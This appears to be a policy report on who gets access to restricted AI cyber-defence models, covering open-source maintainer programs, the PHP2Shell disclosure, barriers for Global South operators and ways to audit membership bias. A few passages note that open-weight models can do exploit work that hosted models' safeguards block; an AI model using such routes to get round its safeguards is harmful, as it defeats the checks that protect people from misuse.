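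The Defender Advantage Fund aims to patch live vulnerabilities in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching in ways others can copy, and help projects resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic describes the recipients as organisations, so a lone maintainer would normally benefit through one of them.

Credits pay for computing, which is rarely what a volunteer project lacks most. At Mythos 5.2 prices, $35 million would buy about 257,000 code checks like the water utility's $136 monthly check in the earlier example. If each check produced 20 findings that took two hours each to verify and fix, the work would take over 10 million hours, or about 5,000 years for one person working full time. The model can reduce this work by writing patches, but someone who understands the project still has to review them.

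Patch the Planet supplies people as well as computing. OpenAI built it with Trail of Bits, a security research firm. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers first ask the maintainers where they need help. They then search the code with OpenAI's models, reproduce each suspected flaw, remove duplicates and write patches. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws.

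Selected projects also get six months of ChatGPT Pro, credits for OpenAI's developer service, and conditional access to Codex Security, a tool that helps find and fix flaws in code. In the first round, the engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's strongest cyber model, but the package for maintainers did not include this restricted model. A project could therefore benefit from the model even if nobody on the project could use it. More than 30 projects had joined by the end of the first week, and others were on a waitlist.

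### Receiving reports and holding the tool

Maintainers who can run the model choose when to scan. They can check new code before releasing it, test whether a patch removes a flaw, and stop looking for bugs until they have dealt with the backlog. Those who only receive reports can't control how fast the reports arrive, and even correct reports add work.

How much work a vulnerability report creates for maintainers depends on what the sender has done first. When Anthropic scans open-source software, outside security firms help check Claude's findings and notify maintainers privately. Anthropic decides whom to contact based on how severe the flaws are and how many reports the maintainers already have (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers don't need to apply or prove their identity to receive these reports.

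On 2 November, Anthropic lowered its count of findings reported to maintainers, mainly because many were duplicates of its other findings, so some maintainers may have investigated the same bug twice.

Trail of Bits has published comments from maintainers who took part in Patch the Planet. One, whose project had undergone a security audit the year before, said the engineers found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. Another said that other AI-generated reports usually identified a real bug but were almost always wrong about the project's security model. The comments are anonymous and appear on a page promoting the program, so they aren't a measure of participants' average satisfaction. They do show that maintainers value reports with steps to reproduce the bug, a realistic severity rating and a working patch.

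Maintainers can also reduce bad reports by documenting which attacks their software is meant to withstand. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) calls such documentation "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives for PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects. Without it, models tended to rate everything as critical.

### How much gets fixed

Some projects can fix flaws quickly. During the first week of Patch the Planet, the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of receiving the reports. Across all 19 projects that week, maintainers accepted 37 of the 64 code changes that Trail of Bits proposed in public.

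By early November, the program covered 72 codebases and had a long backlog.

| Status of confirmed issues | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No patch written | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written but not yet accepted | 207 | 10% |
| Patch accepted | 472 | 23% |
| Total | 2,055 | 100% |

Maintainers had accepted 70% of the patches that existed, and may yet accept some of the rest. But two-thirds of the issues, an average of 19 per codebase, had no patch, even with a professional security firm helping. One maintainer said, "It will take us a while to get through them all".

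The share fixed was still much higher than the 0.8% VulnCheck counted for Glasswing's open-source findings after five months. The figures are from different dates and may count findings at different stages, and projects that applied to Patch the Planet had maintainers who wanted help. But the difference is large enough to suggest that sending engineers with patches gets more flaws fixed than sending reports alone.

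PHP's maintainers have had a particularly heavy workload. People often try new security tools on PHP because it is popular, but its complexity makes the automated results less reliable than those for ordinary libraries. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors who read each report and try to reproduce it before giving a verdict. In September, the PHP Foundation temporarily brought in another developer to handle the growing number of reports that weren't vulnerabilities but still led to useful improvements. The Alpha-Omega grant also paid for this, according to the foundation's *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (2026).

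Maintainers of PHP libraries were more positive. Many told Dusch in June that the reports they received had improved a lot in recent months, and that they could check these reports with their own coding agents. The burden therefore varies widely between projects, and a maintainer of a well-documented library may manage with public tools.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

On 21 October, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell. Either could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that one flaw was triggered when a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment. PHP could leave some internal data incomplete and later treat it as valid, which corrupted memory.

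The PHP Foundation had secured a place for PHP in Patch the Planet, and the security firm Calif audited the code. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif found the first flaw in August with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's general model. Google's security company Wiz said it found both flaws independently a few weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own tool, Wiz Atlas.

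Calif said it used only generally available models, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. This weakens the claim that maintainers need a restricted model to find serious flaws. But someone with an ordinary account might not have been able to do the same work, because OpenAI lets some approved customers use its general models with the filters off.

PHP's own people had some access to stronger tools. Dusch had been using the extended cyber capabilities since at least June, and his team worked alongside PHP's security team, which is separate from the foundation. But in June he was too busy with other projects to work much on PHP's core code, and a working exploit came from Calif's audit instead.

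*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a PHP core developer had noticed one of the flaws in 2024 while fixing a different problem. Someone suggested how an attacker might use it, but nobody found a practical way to do so, and the team prioritized clearer problems.

The team also had trouble agreeing on a fix. One option would have broken existing programs, another would have made denial-of-service attacks easier, and a third would have required changes to thousands of third-party extensions. Work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation later called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the security team's decision process and lack of resources.

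A stronger model could not have settled that disagreement, but it might have made it harder to postpone fixing the flaw. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that everyone agreed the danger was real once Calif showed PHP's security team a working exploit.

Three developers then worked day and night on the fix. They could drop everything else because the PHP Foundation pays them full time. The same mistake could occur in many parts of PHP's code, so they had to find every instance. Meanwhile, distributors such as Debian and Red Hat prepared updated packages, Cloudflare and other companies prepared rules to block attacks, and OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the PHP team didn't know.

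Word of the flaws got out before everyone was ready. On 20 October, their catalogue numbers began circulating online, and PHP brought its release forward by a day. Calif then accidentally published a video of its exploit. Chainguard, which supplies software images, released patched versions more than six hours before the agreed time, giving attackers a chance to compare the old and new code. Several security companies saw attempted attacks before PHP released its patches, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026).

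Four weeks later, the November release corrected an incomplete PHP2Shell fix and other critical flaws, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

OpenAI responded to the episode with a five-stage plan for disclosing flaws that AI finds. Under the plan, maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*). This gives maintainers more control, but Calif and Chainguard both knew about the PHP flaws in advance, so a plan like this still depends on the people maintainers tell.

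Few projects could have responded as PHP did. It had full-time developers, a foundation, a grant-funded security engineer and a free professional audit. A library maintained by two volunteers might have had nobody available to work on the same report until the weekend.

### Direct access, paid work and independence

The best argument for giving maintainers direct access is that they know their code and shouldn't have to wait for an outside engineer. Patch the Planet provides one week of dedicated review, but projects add new code, and new flaws, all year. Dusch's experience also shows that some maintainers get refusals when they try to prove a flaw is exploitable. But many of the maintainers he spoke to could check reports with ordinary coding agents, so a restricted model seems to matter most for a smaller number of difficult flaws.

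The PHP Foundation is mainly asking for money. Daubois and Dusch have both asked companies that rely on PHP to sponsor the foundation's work. The October emergency supports their case, because AI found the flaws quickly, but fixing them required people who could set aside all other work and agree on a change to code that millions of websites use.

Cash and credits aren't interchangeable. At $200,000 per engineer per year, $35 million in cash would pay for 175 engineers for a year. Anthropic couldn't simply replace its credits with that much cash, because the credits probably cost it less to supply than their listed price. But it could require each grant recipient to set aside paid time for reviewing patches, or add a smaller cash payment to each grant.

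Some maintainers may also object to identity checks. Open-source projects often judge contributors by their code, and some maintainers have good reasons to keep their legal names private. A maintainer who has worked under a pseudonym for ten years may not want to send a passport to Persona just to check a bug report with a restricted model.

A long record of good contributions doesn't prove that a maintainer is honest. In 2024, an engineer discovered that a maintainer of the compression tool XZ Utils, known only as Jia Tan, had hidden a backdoor in it after about two years of useful work. This is a good reason to verify people before giving them the ability to build exploits, but a weaker reason to deny maintainers finished patches or reports about their own code, which they could receive without an identity check.

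A developer could also let maintainers prove their role in a project directly. It could give an applicant a random code to publish in the project's official repository, much as companies prove that they control a web domain. This would replace the registration number and company domain as evidence of a connection to the software, though it wouldn't show that the applicant is honest.

Maintainers may also object to AI companies deciding which projects matter. Anthropic picks the software it scans, and OpenAI and Trail of Bits select the projects for Patch the Planet without publishing a scoring system. The companies could favour software they use or flaws that make good publicity. Foundations could make some of these choices instead, although many depend on donations from the same companies. Alpha-Omega has several large donors, which makes it harder for any one of them to set its priorities.

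The evidence supports paying people to fix flaws and giving them access to the restricted models, whether they work for one project or for a foundation that serves many. Quick, low-tier access also helps individual maintainers, who can then check reports without waiting for help. If a project has no paid staff, the AI developer should find someone to write and test patches before sending more findings.

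## How operators in the Global South fare

Most operators in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia) can apply to the same programs as operators elsewhere. But many, like volunteer maintainers, lack the documents, money or staff needed to meet the rules. None of the 12 launch partners Anthropic named in April came from these countries, according to *Claude Mythos*, a policy paper critical of the company's access rules.

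### India's payment firms, software companies and central bank

Three Indian payment companies had pushed Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview by 17 April, ten days after the company announced the model, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). One97 Communications (which owns the payment app Paytm), Razorpay and Pine Labs wanted to use the model to look for flaws in their own systems.

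India's IT ministry and Nasscom, the software industry's trade body, held meetings to seek access. Officials also raised the matter in talks with the US administration, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns*.

In late May, unnamed officials said that Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) were testing their software for weaknesses that Mythos could exploit. Infosys wanted to write patches for Finacle, its widely used banking software, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026). It is unclear whether either company had access to Mythos.

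Anthropic's expansion of Project Glasswing on 2 June included India. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that there were fewer than ten Indian members, public and private, and that neither Anthropic nor the members had identified them. Even nine members would be only 6% of the roughly 150 organisations added that day, while India has about 18% of the world's people.

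The payment companies may not have been among them. *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30* (Kawale and Panda, 2026) reports that a senior executive at one such company said on 17 June that firms in the sector were still waiting for Anthropic's approval. The US export controls were then five days old, so they may explain part of the wait, but not the two months before they began.

The Reserve Bank of India told banks and other firms it regulates to prepare for attacks by models like Mythos. By the end of June, they had to assess the gaps in their defences, get their boards to approve the assessment and draw up a plan with deadlines. The work included using AI to test their systems, but most of them had to use a weaker model than Mythos. A consultant at EY India suggested starting with systems exposed to the internet and using any capable frontier model.

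Indian officials differed in how worried they sounded. In April, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called Mythos a new challenge and said India needed "something far more versatile" to counter such threats, according to Business Today's *We need something far more versatile* (2026). In June, Swaminathan J, a deputy governor of the central bank, said the bank was "fully prepared" and that details of how Indian firms would join Anthropic's program were still to come.

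### South Africa and Thailand

Capitec, South Africa's largest retail bank by number of customers, applied for access to Mythos in April. Its chief executive, Graham Lee, told the South African news site TechCentral that the bank had passed a first stage with Amazon Web Services and was in direct talks with Anthropic. Lee supported giving defenders a head start, although Capitec did not yet have access.

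Standard Bank, a competitor with more than 350 security staff, relied on outside security companies, many of which were testing advanced AI tools. It also supported a restricted release. The South African Reserve Bank said only that it was monitoring developments. Its governor and the head of the country's treasury sit on the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. In May, Anthropic planned to brief the board on flaws that Mythos had found in the global financial system, according to TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026). Regulators can learn about risks from a briefing, but they can't use it to examine a South African bank's systems.

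In August, Thailand's national incident-response team, ThaiCERT, told readers they could benefit from Mythos 5 mainly through security companies' products. Its notice, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), did not mention any access for the team itself.

| Organisation | What it sought or did in 2026 | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs (India) | Asked for Mythos in April | Firms in the sector still waiting in mid-June |
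| Infosys and TCS (India) | Tested their software in May | Infosys planned patches for Finacle |
| Fewer than ten unnamed Indian bodies | Joined Project Glasswing in June | Admitted |
| Capitec (South Africa) | Applied for Mythos in April | In talks with Anthropic that month |
| Standard Bank (South Africa) | Worked through security companies | Indirect help only |
| ThaiCERT (Thailand) | Publicised the August options | No access of its own mentioned |

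The table contains no confirmed refusals, but that doesn't show they are rare. A bank has little reason to announce that an AI company turned it down, since customers might take the refusal as a sign of weak security.

Institutions in rich countries also had to wait. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve lacked Mythos Preview for at least three months, even though it had helped warn the largest American banks about the model. But several banks that the Fed supervises had the model, whereas no South African bank was known to have it when Capitec applied.

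### Formal exclusion

Few countries in the Global South are formally excluded. Under OpenAI's June list of supported countries, a hospital in Lagos could apply but one in Caracas could not.

The companies' financial help is more restricted. OpenAI started its subsidy in the United States, and Anthropic's credits and discounts for governments were for American governments. So when OpenAI's subsidy began, a small water utility in Ohio could ask for it, but one in Ghana could not, even though its budget was probably smaller.

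### Practical barriers

A security firm in Nairobi faces the same written CVP requirements as one in Denver but may find several of them harder to meet.

The first obstacle is payment. Anthropic doesn't offer the CVP on its free plan, and some countries limit how much their residents can spend abroad by card. An operator that already has an account with a large cloud company may avoid this problem by applying through that account.

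Identity documents are probably a smaller obstacle, because Anthropic accepts the common kinds from most countries. However, someone who has ID only on their phone would need a physical card.

Company records can be a bigger problem. If a country's company register isn't online, the applicant can upload a full, dated document instead, but the reviewer then has less to check it against. A utility that wants Red Team Access for its own testers must supply a sector registry listing, which it can't do if its government doesn't keep such a registry. A client reference in Amharic helps only if a reviewer can read it or get it translated.

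Some operators also worry about sending data abroad. Indian payment firms were considering whether using an advanced model could expose details of their internal systems or conflict with rules that require certain data to stay in India. *Claude AI Gets India Data Residency* (Shinde, 2026) reports that Claude gained an option in August to keep data in India. This helps with ordinary use, but a bank that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock still needs a data retention exemption to use the CVP there.

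Prices in dollars are also harder to afford in poorer countries. The table compares three costs from earlier sections with economic output per person in 2024, which was about $86,000 in the United States and $2,700 in India.

| Cost | Price | Share of US output per person | Share of Indian output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCP course and exam for one tester | $1,749 | 2% | 65% |
| First year of full FIRST membership, at the undated rates | $2,800 | 3% | 104% |
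| The small water utility's yearly model bill | $4,128 | 5% | 153% |

These shares exaggerate the burden on security firms and banks, which earn and pay far more than the national average. Capitec could easily afford all three, but a municipal water company or a new two-person testing firm would find them much harder to pay.

Free credits do relatively more good in poorer countries, where wages are lower, provided the operator has staff who can use the results. In the earlier example, staff time made up most of the American utility's costs, so free credits would have cut the total by less than 9%. If staff cost $8 an hour instead of $60, the same 740 hours would cost $5,920 and the model would account for 41% of the total.

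Many operators in the Global South may not meet the 2025 framework's baseline conditions for access. African banks average about 2 out of 5 on a measure of cybersecurity maturity, compared with 3.4 for banks worldwide, according to Boston Consulting Group data reported by the newsletter CybAfrique. Officials from Botswana, Togo and Tunisia have acknowledged gaps in their banks' security. Such banks could be a high priority under the framework and still fail its conditions.

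### Who holds the credentials

One way to measure the practical barrier is to count the organisations in each country that already hold a credential Anthropic accepts. The best available figures are for CVE Numbering Authorities.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authorities* (2021) listed 184 authorities by country as of 14 September 2021. The table compares their distribution with approximate shares of the world's population that year.

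| Place | Authorities | Share of authorities | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 101 | 55% | 4% |
| South and Southeast Asia | 3 (India 2, Vietnam 1) | 1.6% | 33% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 (Colombia) | 0.5% | 8% |
| Africa | 0 | 0% | 18% |

The United States had one authority for every 3.3 million people, while the other three regions together had one for every 1.2 billion. Counting internet users instead of population would narrow this gap only slightly. If half the people in those regions were online, they would make up nearly half of the world's roughly 5 billion internet users, but the regions had only 2% of the authorities.

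The figures are five years old, and the regions have gained authorities since. The CVE Program later announced the addition of Shop Beat, a South African company, and senhasegura, a Brazilian one. India's national incident-response team, CERT-In, is also an authority and covers all products designed, developed and manufactured in India, according to Vikaspedia's *CERT-In authorized as CVE Numbering Authority*. The zero for Africa is therefore out of date, though these three additions would not change the pattern.

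The pattern doesn't prove that the credential is unfair, because a country with few authorities may just have a small software industry. Most authorities in 2021 were software vendors or projects, and the United States has far more large software companies than Africa does. To test for unfairness, we would need to know how many capable security firms each country has and what share of them hold an accepted credential. If Kenyan and American firms of equal skill held credentials at the same rate, the rule would treat them equally, but Kenya's hospitals would still have few local firms to turn to.

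Other credentials may also be distributed differently. A CVE credit is free, so it is probably the easiest route for a skilled firm in a poor country. FIRST membership is probably harder to get where few teams have joined, because sponsors are harder to find. National incident-response teams often gain international recognition by joining FIRST, but some countries have no national team, according to *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025), a report by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

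### Substitutes for restricted models

Operators without access can hire a security company that has it. A bank in Bangkok can get alerts and patches this way, but it can't direct the model, and a foreign vendor may have no product for software written in Thailand. The bank's service could also suddenly get worse if Anthropic ended the vendor's access or the US government restricted the model again.

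A local vendor would avoid some of these problems. A testing firm in Accra could charge local rates, work in local languages and learn how Ghanaian banks and utilities set up their systems. Defense Access and approval for a managed service would be enough for much of this work, so Anthropic could protect many small operators by helping a few such firms apply.

Publicly available models are easier to get than restricted ones, and the routine work they allow may already be more than an overworked team can handle. They are less useful for malware analysis and exploit testing, which safeguards often block. They also leave the operator dependent on the developer, as when Fable 5 users lost access to the model in June.

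An operator can run an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, on its own computers, keep all its data in the country and continue using the model whatever Washington or the developer decides. Kimi K3.1 Pro may also be good enough for some of the work that safeguards block, since even the older Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the exploit demonstration that prompted the June export controls.

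The operator then has to supply what a developer normally provides. Large models need servers with several specialised chips, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and staff to maintain them. Renting the servers costs less at first but makes the operator dependent on a cloud company again. Nobody outside the organisation watches for misuse, so a dishonest employee is harder to catch. The operator also relies on Moonshot to keep publishing new weights. Some foreign banks may not accept a supplier that runs a Chinese model on their data.

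Most small operators would probably do best with a public model for routine work and a local security firm for the rest. A central bank or national payment network has more reason to pay for an open-weight model as well, because it must not lose its tools during an attack.

### Promises to widen access

On 2 June, Anthropic said that it intended to expand Project Glasswing's geographical reach "much further". It did not name the countries in that day's expansion. India's partners in the round included members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, according to Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?*

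Anthropic has partly kept this promise. Since 6 October, a defender in any country the company serves has been able to apply for Mythos through the CVP without waiting for an invitation. This is an improvement for a bank like Capitec, which had to negotiate in April. Outsiders can't judge whether the change has brought in many operators from the Global South unless Anthropic publishes its members by country.

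OpenAI set itself a shorter deadline, saying on 3 September that it intended to extend its subsidy to partner countries within weeks. Its offer to Ukraine later that month shows that it acted quickly abroad, but not that it reached poorer regions. OpenAI wants recipients to use the subsidy by early March 2027, so utilities in a country that joined in December would have about three months to apply, pass the checks, train their staff and use the credits.

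### Global fixes and local systems

Supporters of a narrow rollout can reply that patches for widely used software reach these countries anyway. Patches for Indian software can also protect users abroad. If Infosys fixes a flaw in Finacle, banks in other countries can install the patch.

This reply is weaker for systems that only one country uses, because a foreign software company scanning its own products won't find flaws in those systems' custom code. India's Aadhaar identity program, for example, is meant to cover 1.4 billion people, and Infosys runs the country's service-tax system, according to ThePrint. Local operators do look for flaws themselves. An Indian executive told Kawale and Panda that companies routinely patch weaknesses in UPI, the country's instant payment network, and that restricting who can connect to it also limits the risk.

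Anthropic's 100-million-person rule of thumb from June favors large countries. A national system in India can easily serve that many people. But only four of Africa's 54 countries (Nigeria, Ethiopia, Egypt and the Democratic Republic of the Congo) have populations that large, so a domestic payment network or tax system in any of the others could not reach the threshold even if the whole country relied on it. A developer could correct for this by also considering what share of a country's population depends on the system.

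Brazil's recent bank thefts show what local systems need protection from. On 30 June 2025, an attacker broke into C&M Software, a Brazilian company that provides services to financial institutions. The attacker took money from at least six institutions' reserve accounts at the central bank, apparently using leaked customer credentials, according to *Ataque bilionário ao sistema financeiro* (2025), a report from LACNIC, Latin America's internet address registry.

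Opice Blum (2026) described two other cases in a presentation to Brazilian incident-response teams. In one, an employee installed a legitimate remote-access program, and thieves then made hundreds of overnight transfers of 300,000 to 1 million reais each, without using custom malware or a zero-day. In the other, which cost an estimated 43 million reais, someone had set up a software-building tool from an unofficial copy that contained a backdoor, and the intruders found database passwords stored there as plain text.

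Patches from global software companies would probably not have prevented any of these thefts, so the cases weaken the argument that shared fixes are enough. But they also don't show that the victims needed Mythos. A public model could have flagged that passwords were stored in plain text, and stronger login rules might have stopped someone from using leaked credentials. Three cases are too few to show how most attacks in Brazil happen, but in these the missing protection was basic security work on local systems.

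Access to restricted models would help most where a country depends on custom code that nobody has examined closely, such as the code for a national payment switch or tax system. The national incident-response team is a natural first applicant, because it can examine several such systems with their owners' permission and pass the findings to people who can fix them. In countries without a national team, a central bank or a local security firm would have to take on that work.

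## Testing for a tilt toward large firms and allied states

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a breakdown of its members by country or size. Outsiders testing whether the programs favour large firms or American allies therefore have to rely mostly on names that companies and journalists have made public. Their choices of what to count, what to compare it with and which date to use can each change the result.

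### Choosing a unit, a benchmark and a date

Suppose a program admits 10 large American software vendors and 90 small security firms from other countries. The numbers are invented.

| Unit | American vendors | Foreign firms | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Seats (individual users) | 750 | 450 | 63% |
| Credits | $20 million | $4.5 million | 82% |
| People protected | 1 billion users, of whom 200 million are American | 9 million, none American | 20% |

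This program looks generous to small foreign firms when measured by number of organisations, but like a subsidy for large American firms when measured by credits. Counting the people protected comes closest to the purpose of these programs, but it depends on estimates that outsiders can't check, such as Anthropic's figure of 100 million people for most of its June partners. In practice, outsiders can count only organisations.

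A simple measure of tilt divides a group's share of the participants by its share of some benchmark:

tilt = share of participants ÷ share of benchmark

All 12 of Glasswing's named launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. Dividing the American share of partners by the American share of a benchmark group measures the tilt, and a result of 1 means no tilt. If the benchmark is everyone at risk from cyberattacks, the result is about 25, because the United States has about 4% of the world's people. If the benchmark is qualified defenders, with the 2021 list of CVE Numbering Authorities as a stand-in, the result is 1.8, because American organisations made up 55% of that list.

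The large figure measures how much the distribution of partners differed from that of the people who need protection. The small one is better evidence of whether Anthropic passed over capable foreign organisations, although the list is old and consists mostly of software vendors. A comparison with all applicants would show whether reviewers treat similar applications alike, but it would leave out defenders whom the rules discourage from applying. That comparison is also impossible for Glasswing's launch, because Anthropic chose those partners without an application process.

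The date matters because membership changed quickly. ABI Research, a technology analysis firm, described the European Union as largely excluded from Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing. That matches the participants named in April, but the June expansion reportedly reached seven EU countries. Announcements also don't reliably show who is using a model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a report on 2 June that ENISA had received access, but the agency was still waiting for it. An auditor should record the dates of the offer, the approval and the first use separately.

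### Coding the named participants

Three official lists include enough names to code: Glasswing's launch partners, the organisations OpenAI named on 16 April, and the partners OpenAI named on 10 August. The lists don't include headquarters or staff numbers, so those in the table come from general knowledge of the companies.

| | Glasswing launch, 7 April | OpenAI list, 16 April | OpenAI partners, 10 August |
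|---|---|---|---|
| Named organisations | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| **Headquarters** | | | |
| United States | 12 | 17 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ireland | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Size** | | | |
| 1,000 employees or more | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| Fewer than 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Type** | | | |
| Technology company | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Security company | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Bank or investment firm | 1 | 8 | 0 |
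| Consultancy or IT services | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the coding required judgement. Cisco and Cloudflare sell security products but are coded here as technology companies. EY, KPMG and PwC are networks of national firms with coordinating bodies in the UK, so their American work may involve only American staff. Sophos is based in England but has an American owner. Anthropic counted itself among its 12 launch partners, and leaving it out would not change the pattern.

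Several organisations appear more than once, so the 45 entries represent 35 different organisations.

| | 1,000 employees or more | Fewer than 1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 25 | 3 | 28 |
| Foreign | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 32 | 3 | 35 |

The three smaller organisations are the Linux Foundation and two security companies, iVerify and SpecterOps. No small foreign organisation appears on any list, but this is weak evidence that such organisations face a double disadvantage. The lists include so few small organisations and so few foreign ones that we would expect only 0.6 to be both if size and country were unrelated.

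The participants that developers chose to list tilt strongly toward large firms. The tilt is probably weaker among all participants, because a company announcing a new program has good reason to mention Apple and JPMorganChase before a 20-person testing firm.

### What the missing names hide

Anthropic officially named 12 of the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing after the June expansion, or 6%. News reports and members' announcements identify at least a dozen more. For example, Akamai, which runs a large content delivery network, announced its participation. ComplexDiscovery relayed reports that the login company Okta and several South Korean companies had joined.

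About 175 members therefore remain unidentified, and the American share could be anywhere from 9% to 91% based on the public record. The lower limit comes from the 18 or more known members that are American. The upper limit comes from the June group, which spanned more than 15 countries and included four known South Korean members, so at least 18 members must be foreign. The share of small organisations is just as uncertain.

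The reported countries provide more evidence about alliances. ComplexDiscovery's list includes seven EU countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Belgium and the Netherlands), along with Switzerland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia and New Zealand. Only India and Switzerland have no defence treaty with the United States, although the US suspended its obligations to New Zealand in the 1980s. India is also the only Global South country on the list.

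This looks like a tilt toward allies. Anthropic gave a reason for one at launch, when it called AI-assisted attacks a security priority for "democratic states" and said it wanted the US and its allies to keep their lead in AI. But most of these countries are also rich and have large technology industries. To separate the effect of alliance from that of wealth, an auditor would need the number of members in each country and a comparison with rich countries outside the alliance system, such as Austria and Singapore.

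OpenAI's membership is even less visible. Its two lists name 28 different organisations, but in September it counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. The unnamed ones could include hundreds of small utilities or hundreds of departments in large companies.

### Whether applications changed the mix

All 24 organisations on the two April lists were American. By August, seven of OpenAI's 16 partners had headquarters outside the United States, but almost all of the partners were still large. The August list had a different purpose. It named companies that would use the models to serve customers, which favours consultancies with offices around the world. The increase in foreign partners therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had begun to admit more foreign defenders for their own work.

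Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers a better test because defenders could apply to it. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* notes that the program has no official public roster. Some members have announced their acceptance, including Cymulate, Cycode, Reclaim Security, Escape and Secure.com itself. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported another acceptance in August. Anthropic also approved Fintable, a small company that connects bank accounts to spreadsheets, in an email of 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026).

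All seven companies have fewer than 1,000 employees. Escape began in France, and Cymulate and Cycode began in Israel, so the group isn't entirely American in origin. Open applications evidently let in smaller companies than the ones developers had picked and named in April.

This evidence is limited in two ways. The sample probably overstates the share of security vendors, because they advertise their admission to win customers, while a hospital or water company has little reason to. Secure.com gives a similar warning about its own survey of members. Also, companies admitted before 6 October joined the CVP before it included Mythos.

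The October tiers opened Mythos itself to small companies and individuals. Membership has almost certainly grown since, but outsiders can't tell whether small or foreign organisations make up a larger share of members than they did in June.

### Four explanations for a tilt

The remedy for a tilt depends on its cause. A developer that favours its customers should change how it chooses who gets access, while one that can't afford to vet small firms needs a cheaper way to check them.

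| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A few firms make the most important software | Organisations with equal reach have equal chances, whatever their size or country | The reach of organisations that did and didn't get in |
| Large firms are cheaper to vet | The share of small firms rises when checks become quicker | Staff hours and decision times by size of applicant |
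| Law restricts foreigners | Foreign approvals fall when controls begin and recover when they end | Foreign approvals by week and tier, and the number of government objections |
| Developers favour customers and partners | Firms with existing business ties get in ahead of others with equal reach | Each candidate's spending, investments and supply contracts before the decision |

The first explanation, shared software, has some support. Mosk attributes about 9% of the vulnerabilities publicly disclosed between January 2024 and March 2026, before the launch, to 13 Glasswing firms (the 12 launch partners and IBM). Attackers exploited 1.8% of these firms' vulnerabilities within two months, twice the rate for other non-Chinese firms. This fits the idea that attackers concentrate on widely used products. But shared software doesn't explain OpenAI's April list, where almost half of the names were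 financial firms that mainly protect their own systems.

The small companies in the CVP fit the second explanation. They appeared once applicants could send in their own evidence, which meant Anthropic no longer had to find and investigate each candidate itself. But they would also have appeared if Anthropic had become more willing to take risks with its weaker models, so the effort of vetting may not be the reason.

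The export controls began in June and lasted 18 days, so they can't explain why the April lists were entirely American. Informal pressure may have mattered earlier, since the White House opposed an expansion in late April. Comparing the CVP's tiers could test the government's influence. American officials help review applications for Specialized Access, the higher tier, but have no published role in Defense Access. If foreign applicants do much worse than American applicants with similar evidence only in Specialized Access, government review is a likely cause.

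Among the launch partners, Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft and NVIDIA had agreed to invest. These companies also supply software, cloud services or chips to much of the world, so Anthropic might have chosen them without those ties. A better test would compare two companies with similar reach, only one of which was already a customer or investor. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, so a record of which organisations lobbied and which gained access would also help.

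With data on enough candidates, an auditor could test all four explanations at once by estimating

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × reach + b₂ × size + b₃ × foreign + b₄ × business tie

p is the chance of admission, and each b measures how strongly one characteristic is associated with it when the others stay the same. If b₃ is well below zero in a model without reach but close to zero once reach is included, foreign organisations were admitted less often because they had fewer users. If b₄ stays well above zero, partners were admitted more often than their reach would justify. Estimating how much work vetting takes would also require data on staff hours, because size alone could reflect several things.

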